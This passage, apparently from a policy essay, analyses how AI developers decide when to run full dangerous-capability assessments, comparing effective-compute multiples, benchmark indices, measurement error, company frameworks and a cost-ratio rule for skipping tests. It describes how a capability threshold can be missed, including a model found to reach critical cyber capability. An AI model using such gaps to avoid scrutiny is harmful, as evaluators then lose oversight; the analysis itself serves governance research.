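| GPT-4o to o3 | −0.002 | 22 points | about 250 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 0 | 10 points | about 12 |

The last column uses the earlier conversion for Epoch's index, in which a fourfold increase in compute adds about 5.5 points. This requires the two indices to share a scale, which is plausible because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both.

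GPT-4.5 was mainly a larger pretrained model, and its loss fell by 0.028 while its score rose by 10 points. At that rate, o3's fall of 0.002 would have added less than one point, but o3 gained 22. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Neither the loss nor the index gives o3 a multiple that is a sound basis for a decision. The loss gives a multiple close to 1, which leaves out the reinforcement learning. The index gives about 250, but only if a slope measured on LLaMA models holds across a 250-fold increase in compute.

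Longer thinking at run time adds another complication, because the score then depends on how long the developer lets the model think. Suppose a model scores 55% on a test with a short thinking limit and 75% with a long one, and a fourfold increase in baseline compute normally adds 10 points. The two scores give effective-compute estimates that differ by a factor of 16. A developer can standardise the limit, but if its baseline models don't think before answering, it can't use them to choose the right limit.

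### Three tests that disagree

Suppose a developer tests a new model on biology questions, general science problems and long coding tasks, and gets effective-compute multiples of 2, 3.5 and 9. If the trigger is 4, the geometric mean (3.98) and the median (3.5) fall below it, but the arithmetic mean (4.8) is above it. Whether the developer has to run a full assessment therefore depends on which average it chose.

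Noise is unlikely to explain the spread. If each multiple has a log standard error of 0.15 from noise, the gap between 2 and 9 is about seven standard errors. The new model has no single position on the curve, since a baseline model with four times the reference model's compute would beat the new model at biology and lose badly to it at coding. The average of the three multiples still looks precise, with a 90% interval of roughly 3.5 to 4.6, and adding more questions would narrow that interval. But the interval describes only the average, so narrowing it would not locate the model on the curve.

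The average also hides the ninefold advance in coding. If the company is mainly worried about a model that can do AI research on its own, that advance should prompt an assessment no matter how little the model has improved at biology.

Real measures of progress diverge too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed none. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

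A simpler policy would be to act on the highest multiple. In the example, this leads to the same decision, since 9 is above the trigger of 4. The two policies differ when the multiples are, say, 1, 1.5 and 3.5. The default rule would still require an assessment, because the pattern doesn't match any baseline model and an ability that nobody tested might have advanced more than 3.5-fold. A developer has most reason to complain in this case, because no test has reached the trigger.

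### The default rule and three proposed conditions

If the developer shows that its model belongs on the curve, it can then compare the multiple with the trigger, using the best estimate, an upper bound or a margin. In the running example, the estimate of 2.8 would count only after the developer had shown this.

A developer could nearly always argue that its model is close enough to the curve, so the rule needs conditions that an outsider can check. The three conditions proposed here are not company practice, and their numerical limits are judgements based on the scaling research.

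The first limits how far the curve is extrapolated. The new model's effective compute should be no more than four times that of the largest baseline run. By the earlier rough estimate from Mlodozeniec and Frei's results, plausible curves differ by a factor of 1.9 to 3.4 at that distance. At ten times the largest run, they would differ by a factor of 2.9 to 7.5, which is too much for a trigger of 4. Some scaling laws fitted to small runs have extrapolated well across a factor of ten, so a developer with many baseline runs might justify a looser limit.

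This condition could require a lot of compute, because an old recipe may need more compute than the new model used to reach a similar result. The developer can avoid most of it by using the reference model's own recipe as the baseline, which makes the reference model the largest run on the curve. Any new model that appears to have more than four times the reference model's effective compute has already reached a 4x trigger, so the condition adds no assessments.

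The curve must also meet a limit on fit error. The developer sets aside the largest baseline run, fits the curve to the others, and uses it to infer the missing run's compute from its loss. The estimate should be within 25% of the true figure. With an exponent of 0.15 and a remaining loss of 0.26, this allows an error of about 0.009 nats in loss, more than four times the largest run-to-run variation that Karypis and colleagues measured. Epoch AI compared trends over time in a similar way. It fitted each candidate curve to earlier models, measured its errors on later ones, then added another model and repeated the test.

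Testing the curve only on held-out baseline runs would not catch a case like o3, because every baseline run uses the same recipe. A developer that relies on loss should therefore also check whether its curve predicts the test scores of recent finished models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would fail this check. The predicted score based on its loss is about 130, but it scored 140, which corresponds to a twelvefold error in effective compute.

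The last condition is that the highest multiple from any relevant test should be no more than twice the lowest. Multiples of 2 and 9 fail, but the earlier example of 5.2 on coding and 3.1 on science passes, with a ratio of 1.7. This limit works only if the tests are fairly precise. If three tests each have independent noise of 0.15, a model that belongs on the curve will fail less than 1% of the time. If the noise is 0.35, it will fail about a third of the time, and the developer will run many full assessments only because its tests are too small.

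### Precedents for putting the burden on the developer

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show after full testing that a model was far enough below each danger threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would then upgrade to its Level 3 protections and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need Level 4. In a footnote, Anthropic accepted that it might do this for a substantial period with models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

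That clause applied only after a full assessment. The preliminary check had the opposite default, since a model that fell below the "notably more capable" standard needed no further testing. A model that Anthropic wrongly screened out never reached the full assessment, where doubt counted against the company. The default rule applies the same burden of proof earlier. It would probably take effect more often, but each time it would require a round of testing rather than a change of safeguards.

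The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act, takes a similar approach without a multiple. It allows lighter treatment of a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. For example, the developer can skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires. The reference model must normally have completed the code's full risk process with an acceptable result or been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design and behaviour.

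The new model must meet several conditions for each risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, although the developer can disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk. Developers must allow for measurement error and missing information with a sufficiently wide safety margin, but the code does not specify the size of either margin.

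The code requires every score to be no higher than the reference model's, so a developer can't offset a large gain in coding with a poor result in biology. The test is also much stricter than a 4x trigger. A developer could still adopt the provision as an exemption from the default rule. A small distilled model may be impossible to place on the curve, but if it scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant test and has no new abilities of concern, a full assessment would probably add little.

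### How well old curves fit the models of 2026

OpenAI's loss data run from late 2022 to late 2026. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a recent model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics had about 0.76. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Over nine months, the old line gives a fall of about 0.017, whereas the new line gives about 0.117. Estimates of the speed-up range from about four to ten times, depending on the method.

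The break does not prove that a baseline curve would have failed, because the lines relate loss to release date, while a baseline curve relates loss to compute. If OpenAI simply used much more compute, its new models could lie exactly where an old curve predicted. Commenting on METR's analysis in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes roughly this explanation, suggesting that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Even so, a developer is most likely to end up far beyond its largest baseline run when it suddenly increases scale.

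The loss data more seriously weaken the idea that loss can stand in for ability in general. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. The mismatch reversed in 2026, when loss began to fall quickly but neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's showed a matching break, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use long outputs, which raises benchmark scores without changing loss. Whatever the reason, a developer that had raised its loss-based multiples to fit 2023 to 2025 would have set them too high for 2026.

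Estimates of the right correction also vary widely. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, adjusting their losses for tokeniser differences. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). If each fourfold increase in effective compute adds 5.5 points, loss fails to capture a gain of about 5.7 times a year. A developer relying on loss alone would miss a fourfold increase in about ten months. The result barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code, so the choice of data is unlikely to explain it, but it may not apply to the leading companies' closed models.

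An earlier forum analysis, *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), gives a rough guess that algorithmic progress was worth about 4.5x in effective compute a year on useful tasks, compared with somewhat less than 3x when measured by loss alone. The gain that loss does not capture would then be a little over 1.5x a year. Because estimates of this gain are as far apart as 1.5x and 5.7x, a developer has no reliable factor for correcting a loss-based multiple.

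### Whether the default would apply to almost every model

Nearly every frontier model now combines reinforcement learning, long thinking and a revised recipe. If the curve is based on loss, full reassessment would therefore apply almost every time, and the curve would serve little purpose. Loss fails even as a way to compare two reasoning models. For example, o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1, a gain worth about 5x in effective compute, with almost the same loss.

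Smaller updates could fail too. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, widely known as Claude 3.6 Sonnet, gained 3 points on the index over its predecessor with nearly the same loss. The index implies an effective-compute multiple of about 2.1, while the loss implies about 1. If the developer counted both as tests, the model would narrowly fail a twofold limit on disagreement between them.

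Curves based on task scores are more promising. Epoch AI found that on three of its measures, reasoning models fit their own straight trend well, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. In the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each had one such break, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, with roughly steady progress before and after. If so, a developer loses its curve when its training methods change but can rebuild it from models trained the new way.

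To rebuild the curve, the developer would need more than a trend over time. It would need baseline runs with different amounts of reinforcement learning, all tested with the same thinking limits, and a way to combine the compute used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and thinking into one figure. This is expensive, and the next change of method could make the new curve obsolete.

Defaulting to full reassessment would be less of a burden below the frontier, where developers release many smaller, cheaper models. An exemption like the European one would cover those that score no higher than the reference model on any relevant test. A developer that can't afford to rebuild its curve would end up assessing nearly all of its most advanced models, so it might as well write that into its policy and skip estimating a multiple.

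## Replacing the multiple with other grounds for assessment

All three companies have now taken the fifth option and stopped using a multiple to decide when to test. Google and OpenAI assess each new frontier model before releasing it. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and a separate analysis of any model it judges significantly more capable. These rules don't require an estimate of k, but they rely on judgements with no stated error rate.

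### What a perfectly measured multiple would miss

Even an exact multiple would only measure a model's overall advance, while the danger comes from particular skills such as hacking or designing pathogens. A developer could give each skill its own multiple by estimating how much compute the baseline recipe would have needed to match the new model at that skill alone. Suppose the developer trains heavily on code, so that the hacking multiple equals the overall multiple raised to the power of 1.5. The hacking multiple would then reach 4 when the overall multiple was 2.5, and 4.7 when the overall multiple was exactly 2.8.

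Irregular differences between skills also make the overall multiple a less reliable guide to any one skill. Suppose the hacking multiple matches the overall multiple on average, but individual models vary around that average with an assumed log standard deviation of 0.5, a factor of about 1.6. In the running example, with a best estimate of 2.8 and an s of 0.35, there is a 28% chance that the hacking multiple is 4 or more. Eliminating measurement error would reduce that chance only to 24%.

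Some dangerous abilities may also appear abruptly. If an attack takes 20 steps and every step must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack 12% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes it 54% of the time. A general benchmark that tests single steps would show a gain of only seven percentage points. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its misalignment assessment.

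Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also counted gains from fine-tuning and similar work in months and never combined them with the multiple, which left a further gap. Suppose a model has a multiple of exactly 3, estimated from its loss, and five months of accumulated gains. It reaches neither the 4x limit nor the six-month limit. But if the progress that loss fails to capture runs at 1.5x or 5.7x a year, as estimated earlier, the model's total advance would be about 3.6x or 6.2x. An error bar on the multiple would not include that extra progress.

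### Evidence from recent models

Kaplan's comparison of o3 with GPT-4o showed that a model can gain a great deal of ability with almost no change in its pretraining loss. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it said it was releasing better models more often than ever because advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training. This evidence counts against multiples based on loss, but it doesn't show that a multiple based on test scores would miss a dangerous skill.

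OpenAI's experience with Astra is more relevant to that question. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence of critical cyber capabilities, which the company had earlier warned it could not rule out. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached the critical level, where OpenAI had never placed a model before. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

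An overall effective-compute multiple could not have established whether Astra had a dangerous skill, because it doesn't show which skills have advanced. It might well have prompted the tests, though, since Astra was a new frontier model. The case therefore supports testing dangerous skills directly, but it isn't evidence that a 2x or 4x trigger would have failed to prompt an assessment.

According to Google, assessing severe risks necessarily involves abilities such as reasoning, tool use and scientific understanding, which general benchmarks also measure. So the overall multiple is probably still a guide to danger, though a loose one. A developer could measure how loose it is by plotting its past models' scores on each dangerous-capability test against their effective compute. The scatter would give a measured figure to use instead of the assumed 0.5.

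### The rules now in force

| Company | Default | Further trigger | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months | Public release of a "significantly more capable" model, or internal use of one with significantly greater risks | All models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed |
| Google, April 2026 | Assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment | Material gains that could undermine the case for accepting the risk | The last checkpoint assessed in full |
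| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tests of every frontier model it plans to release | Updates or internal agents with a substantial or unexpectedly significant gain | Risks that existing safeguards reports address |

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, reaching 4x in effective compute meant running a full round of tests. Version 3.4 instead requires Anthropic to publish an analysis of how a significantly more capable model affects its earlier conclusions about risk. For internal models, the rule covers risks from misalignment and automated research, and Anthropic has 30 days to publish after it determines that a model's risks are significantly greater.

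The regular Risk Reports cover all publicly deployed models and some internal ones, as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after that date might not be covered by a Risk Report for about seven months if Anthropic did not judge it significantly more capable. At 11.8x a year, the pace implied by Anthropic's older estimates for the industry, effective compute grows about 4.2-fold in seven months, so relying on the schedule alone would allow roughly as much growth before an assessment as the old trigger did.

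Google no longer needs an estimate when a frontier model is new. It makes an exception for low-risk external deployments, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the responsible governance body accepts the remaining risk. Google treats two checkpoints as versions of the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run.

For later versions of a model, Google's staff look at general benchmark scores and features such as the model's size and origin, and may also run lightweight danger tests. Google requires another full assessment only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or material gains in performance, and Google believes these could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. The second condition is more directly related to danger than a multiple of effective compute is, because a large gain in translation may matter less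 than a small one in virology. But since both conditions must hold, Google can skip an assessment it needed if it underestimates either the gains or their effect on those reasons.

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers a model that OpenAI is about to deploy or update if the model could plausibly reach a danger threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. Its examples include new frontier models, more capable agents used only inside the company, smaller updates with unexpectedly large capability gains, and major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights. Models distilled or fine-tuned from one below the "High" danger threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant capability gain. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

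Every covered model undergoes automated tests of dangerous capabilities. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The group can then order slower investigations, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to elicit dangerous help. OpenAI has in effect replaced an easy general measure with easy tests of the dangers themselves. The new framework's list of 12 key changes does not mention that OpenAI removed its 2x interval.

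In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra neared the critical cyber threshold. OpenAI still used the framework's "Critical" category when it classified Astra on 1 September.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. Its scope depends on legal compute thresholds, so a count of operations still helps decide which models it covers. OpenAI describes using "appropriate safety margins" and treating models as over a danger threshold when it could not rule that out. The second practice resembles an upper-bound rule, but OpenAI does not state the size of the margins or how confident it must be that a model is below a threshold.

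### Where the uncertainty went

Words such as "significantly", "material" and "plausible" have replaced the figures 4, 6 and 2. With a trigger of 4 and an estimate of 2.8, the developer in the running example could calculate a 15% chance that the true multiple was 4 or more. It can't calculate the chance that the model is "significantly more capable" until someone decides how large an advance is significant. One officer might set the line at twofold and another at sixfold, and they would reach opposite decisions about this model even if they agreed about the measurement and its error.

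OpenAI comes close to specifying error rates when it says it aims for tests with "high precision and high recall", but it sets no target for either. Recall is the share of models that have reached a threshold that the tests flag, and precision is the share of flagged models that have reached it. A recall of 95% would mean missing 5% of the models that had reached the threshold.

Testing models directly for dangerous capabilities doesn't remove the uncertainty. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but found that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It did not rely on those assessments alone, because when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 it had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Deciding whether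 a model clearly exceeds Opus 4.5 still takes judgement, but it is easier than deciding whether the model can do a researcher's work. The commitment worked like the default rule for models that a developer cannot place on the curve, in that Anthropic did the extra work despite its doubts about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has also struggled to define its current threshold for automated AI research. In February, it set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, it clarified that "progress" referred to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July, it revised the definition again and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

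In November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both can be true, because one judgement concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. But a reader can't tell whether "uncertain" means a 10% or a 45% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. The difference matters because the policy requires an external review whenever a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a model over this threshold.

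If Anthropic's expectation is right, its calendar rule will also become looser in practice. At double the earlier rate of progress, effective compute would grow about 18-fold in seven months instead of 4.2-fold. Anthropic would presumably judge a model that far ahead to be significantly more capable, but if it did not, the fixed interval would no longer provide much protection.

A company could restore an error rate for skipped assessments without going back to the multiple. Before skipping an assessment, the people responsible would write down the probability that the assessment would change their view of the model's risk. The policy would allow them to skip it only if that probability was within a set limit, such as 5%. The company could later assess a random sample of the skipped models to see how often those people were wrong. The current trigger clauses don't require this.

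### The companies' reasons and the objections

A rule based on releases or dates requires no statistical estimate, and breaches of it are easier to detect. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It could not have identified such a small breach of the 4x rule, because an estimate of 4.1 is hardly distinguishable from one of 3.9.

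The companies rely on judgement mainly because the science is immature. Anthropic does not think it can specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It had already stopped relying on preset tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or be too cautious. Google similarly expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI's reason is more practical. Its frequent releases require automated tests that staff can repeat quickly, with periodic deeper studies to check them.

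These are good reasons not to base the decision on one number, but they don't justify a company keeping its estimate private. Anthropic could publish a rough multiple and its interval alongside the judgement, so that outsiders could see how large an advance the company considers significant.

Writing for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund object in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Independent review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. They are especially concerned that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause, which version 2.2 of the policy applied partly through a 1x comparison in effective compute. They suggest that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level, and commit to working with outside reviewers to help those organisations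 develop.

They became more positive about the policy overall as they studied it. The new reports cover internal models and explain why the company decided to proceed, which no other frontier developer was doing in a structured way. They also prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment that a company won't keep.

Anthropic has since answered part of the objection. From April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could request an external review of any Risk Report. Anthropic also commissions a third-party review of its compliance about once a year, but this covers only procedure. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published an analysis when it judged a model significantly more capable, without deciding whether Anthropic should have judged another model the same way.

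Comparing companies is also harder without the multiples. Each company defined effective compute differently, so the multiples were not fully comparable, but an outsider could see that 2x was meant to be stricter than 6x. Nobody can rank "significantly more capable" against "material increases in performance" in the same way. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a good risk assessment, and would eventually like third parties to determine which developers must provide one.

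The same problem arises when one company changes its own rule. In February 2026, Anthropic's reports had to cover internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. By July, the rule covered only two kinds of risk and compared them with the risks of models in an earlier report. Covering fewer kinds of risk loosens the rule, but it isn't clear whether the new comparison makes the rule stricter or looser overall.

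### Keeping the multiple as one trigger among several

A company could keep the multiple as one trigger for testing without ever letting a low multiple justify skipping a test. It would run a full assessment before a new frontier model's first release, after a set number of months, when the score on a lightweight danger test rose by a set amount, or when the multiple reached 4, whichever came first. Version 2.2 already combined the multiple with a time limit, but a new model that fell below both thresholds could be exempt from a full assessment even if it was about to be released.

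A second trigger helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose judgement alone misses 20% of the models that need an assessment. The best-estimate rule misses 26% of models with a true multiple of 5 when s is 0.35. If the two kinds of error are independent, both triggers miss about 5% of such models. If staff base their judgement on the same benchmark scores as the multiple, the errors overlap and the figure is closer to 20%. A second trigger also leads to more needless assessments. If judgement wrongly requires an assessment for 10% of models and the multiple does so for 21%, as it would at a true multiple of 3, independent errors give a combined rate of about 29%.

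The multiple would be most useful during training and internal use, before a rule based on external release applies. OpenAI tests a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, and Anthropic's 30-day deadline for an internal model starts only when the company determines that the risks are significantly greater. In both cases, someone first has to suspect a problem, which would not be necessary if the company calculated the multiple automatically at regular checkpoints.

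OpenAI has proposed a similar combination for the industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes successive thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI would judge when a model reaches a threshold by using other tests alongside perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is closely related to loss. The exact threshold is still undecided. Loss barely reflected the gains in o3, so the other tests would have to detect when a similar model reaches a threshold.

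A footnote to Anthropic's current policy still uses effective compute to explain what doubling the rate of progress means. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is 9x, and a year at double the rate would bring about 81x. These figures differ by a factor of nine, which is more than six standard errors when s is 0.35. Errors probably grow with the size of the advance. If they grow in proportion to its logarithm, s would be about 1.1 for an 81-fold increase, and the gap would be about two standard errors. A measurement too rough to distinguish 3.5x from 4.5x could therefore still help a company recognise a doubling in the pace of progress.

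## The cost of a needless assessment against a missed one

Any rule for skipping assessments carries some chance of missing a trigger. How large a chance a developer should accept depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed trigger and a needless assessment are about equally bad, the developer can rely on its best estimate of effective compute. If a missed trigger is a hundred times worse, the developer should assess even models that have probably not reached the trigger.

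### The cost-ratio rule

Let c be the cost of a needless assessment, m the cost of a missed one, and p the probability that the true multiple is at or above the trigger, given the developer's estimate. If the developer assesses the model, it has a 1 − p chance of wasting c. If it skips the assessment, it has a p chance of incurring m. Assessing has the lower expected cost when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to

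p > c / (c + m)

The cost of a necessary assessment does not appear as a separate term because m is the loss from skipping one minus what the developer saved on testing.

This is a standard result in decision theory. The companies' trigger clauses set no ratio of m to c, but any rule based on the estimate implies one. The best-estimate rule requires an assessment once p reaches 50%, which is the right cut-off if m equals c. The 95% upper-bound rule requires one once p reaches 5%, which is right if c / (c + m) = 0.05, or m = 19c. With a 99% bound, the cut-off is 1%, which is right if m = 99c. The table shows the estimate at which a developer with a trigger of 4 should start assessing.

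| Cost of a miss | Assess when p exceeds | s = 0.15 | s = 0.35 | s = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = c | 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| m = 3c | 25% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| m = 9c | 10% | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| m = 19c | 5% | 3.1 | 2.25 | 1.6 |
| m = 99c | 1% | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

In the running example, p is 15%, so the developer should assess its model if missing a needed assessment would be more than about 5.5 times as bad as running a needless one.

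The same margin implies a different ratio of m to c at each level of measurement error. Lowering the trigger from 4 to 3 is right if m = 35c when s is 0.15, if m = 3.9c when s is 0.35, and if m = 2.3c when s is 0.55. Two developers with the same lowered trigger could therefore place very different values on a missed assessment relative to a needless one.

The rule also treats every miss as equally bad, although missing a model at 10x is presumably worse than missing one at 4.1x. In the running example, there is only about a 0.1% chance that the true multiple is 8 or more. But if missing such a model were 100 times as bad as missing one between 4x and 8x, these rare cases would nearly double the expected harm from skipping the assessment. The developer should then assess its model even if a miss between 4x and 8x were only three times as bad as a needless assessment.

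### What a different prior changes

These figures again assume a prior that is flat on the logarithmic scale, so that no multiple is favoured before measuring. A developer usually has reason to favour some multiples, because it knows how much its models tend to improve and how long ago it assessed the last one.

Suppose a developer's new models typically have about twice the effective compute of the reference model, with a log standard deviation of 0.5 between models. An estimate of 2.8 times is then higher than expected, probably in part because of measurement error. With an s of 0.35, combining the prior with the measurement gives a most likely multiple of 2.5 and reduces p from 15% to 5%. If new models typically have six times the reference model's effective compute instead, the same estimate is lower than expected, so the most likely multiple becomes 3.6 and p rises to 36%.

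The prior therefore changes the cost ratio that a 95% bound implies. A developer that calculates the bound from the measurement alone starts assessing at an estimate of 2.25. Under the first prior, a model with that estimate has only a 1.6% chance of having reached 4x, so the rule is right if m = 61c instead of 19c. Under the second prior, the chance is 19%, and the rule is right if m = 4.3c. Ignoring the prior makes a developer too cautious after small updates and not cautious enough after large ones.

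A prior based on elapsed time is the easiest for outsiders to check. If effective compute grows at 9x a year, a model finished three months after the last assessment should have about 1.7 times the effective compute of the last assessed model, and one finished nine months after should have about 5.2 times as much. An estimate of 2.8 times is more worrying in the second case because it is more likely to be too low.

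### What an assessment costs

The best evidence on the burden of an assessment is about how long it takes. In 2025, Anthropic's target was about a month. OpenAI took about as long to assess Astra in 2026. OpenAI says it determined on 7 August that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it published its conclusion 25 days later. That assessment covered only one area of risk, though an especially serious one.

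Outside review takes longer still. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report. In November 2026, OpenAI began admitting outside assessors to its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules that cover secure workspaces, disputes and publication. Including such reviews in every full assessment raises c considerably.

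An assessment makes work for senior staff. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a written report on each assessment and feedback from inside and outside the company. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided to release the model, they had to share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust first.

An inconclusive assessment can create more work than the testing itself. Anthropic's 2025 policy required Level 3 protections after such a result, and the company expected the security part alone to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. A needless assessment could lead to this work, but a developer would do most of it only once, and the protections may be worth having anyway.

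Each assessment also affects the quality of others because it takes up the testing team's time. Four month-long rounds a year would take up a third of that time, and two would take a sixth. Anthropic's move from a three-month to a six-month interval suggests that testing time matters. Anthropic reported that overrunning the old deadline by three days had let its teams draw out the model's capabilities better. A rule that triggers many needless assessments could therefore make the necessary ones worse.

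Automation has reduced some of this work, because OpenAI staff can rerun automated tests on each new model with little extra effort. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives no figure for the time or money saved, and the slower studies that check those tests remain. A preliminary check probably takes much less time and money than it did before automation, but a full assessment probably does not.

The financial cost of an assessment depends mostly on whether it delays the release. In a hypothetical case, 40 specialists at $50,000 a month each, including overheads, would cost $2 million for a month's work. If the assessment also delayed a release and the delay cost the company $50 million, the total cost, c, would be $52 million. A company that can test during training should therefore be willing to test more often than one that tests at the end, because its tests are less likely to delay a release.

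A needless assessment is also only partly wasted, because the assessed model becomes the new reference model. Suppose the true multiple is 2.8. Assessing now postpones the next assessment until effective compute has grown fourfold from this model instead of from the old one. On a logarithmic scale, 2.8x is 74% of the way to 4x, so the developer has wasted only about a quarter of an assessment. If c is a quarter of the cost of a full assessment, the developer in the running example should assess whenever a miss would cost more than about 1.4 times as much as a full assessment.

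The results have some value too. They show how quickly a dangerous ability is growing, which helps the developer prepare its next tests.

### What a missed trigger costs

A missed trigger usually delays an assessment, so m depends on the length of the delay and on what could go wrong in the meantime. Suppose a developer tracks its models continuously, but its estimate is always too low by one standard error, a factor of about 1.4 when s is 0.35. The estimate then reaches 4 only when the true multiple is 5.7. The resulting delay is 1.9 months if the multiple grows 9x a year, and just under one month if it grows 81x a year.

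Faster progress shortens the delay in months but not in effective compute. At either pace, the developer tests at 5.7x instead of 4x, so it has used up the same amount of its safety buffer. A shorter delay leaves less time for attackers to misuse an untested model, but also less time for the developer to prepare safeguards. If the developer measures only when it finishes a new model, the delay lasts until the next model is ready or a time limit requires an assessment.

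The harm from a missed assessment is much harder to estimate than the cost of a needless one. A missed assessment leads to harm only if the model is dangerous, a full assessment would have revealed this, the company would have acted on the result, and harm occurs before the next assessment. Each condition makes harm less likely, but the possible harm is enormous. OpenAI's framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

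Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, so the next table instead shows how much a missed trigger would have to increase the probability of a $200 billion harm for each rule to be the right one.

| Rule | Implied cost of a miss | If c is $2 million | If c is $52 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | m = c | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 95% upper bound | m = 19c | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 200 |
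| 99% upper bound | m = 99c | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 39 |

Someone who thinks a missed trigger adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe should want a 99% bound if the assessment takes only staff time. If the assessment also causes a costly delay, the same person should want a rule between the best estimate and the 95% bound.

The company bears most of c and the public most of m, so a company that counted only its own losses would set the ratio too low. This is one reason to let someone else choose it. On the closely related question of how much risk a company may accept, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide, because the answer requires value judgements about harms, benefits, the cost of precautions and uncertainty.

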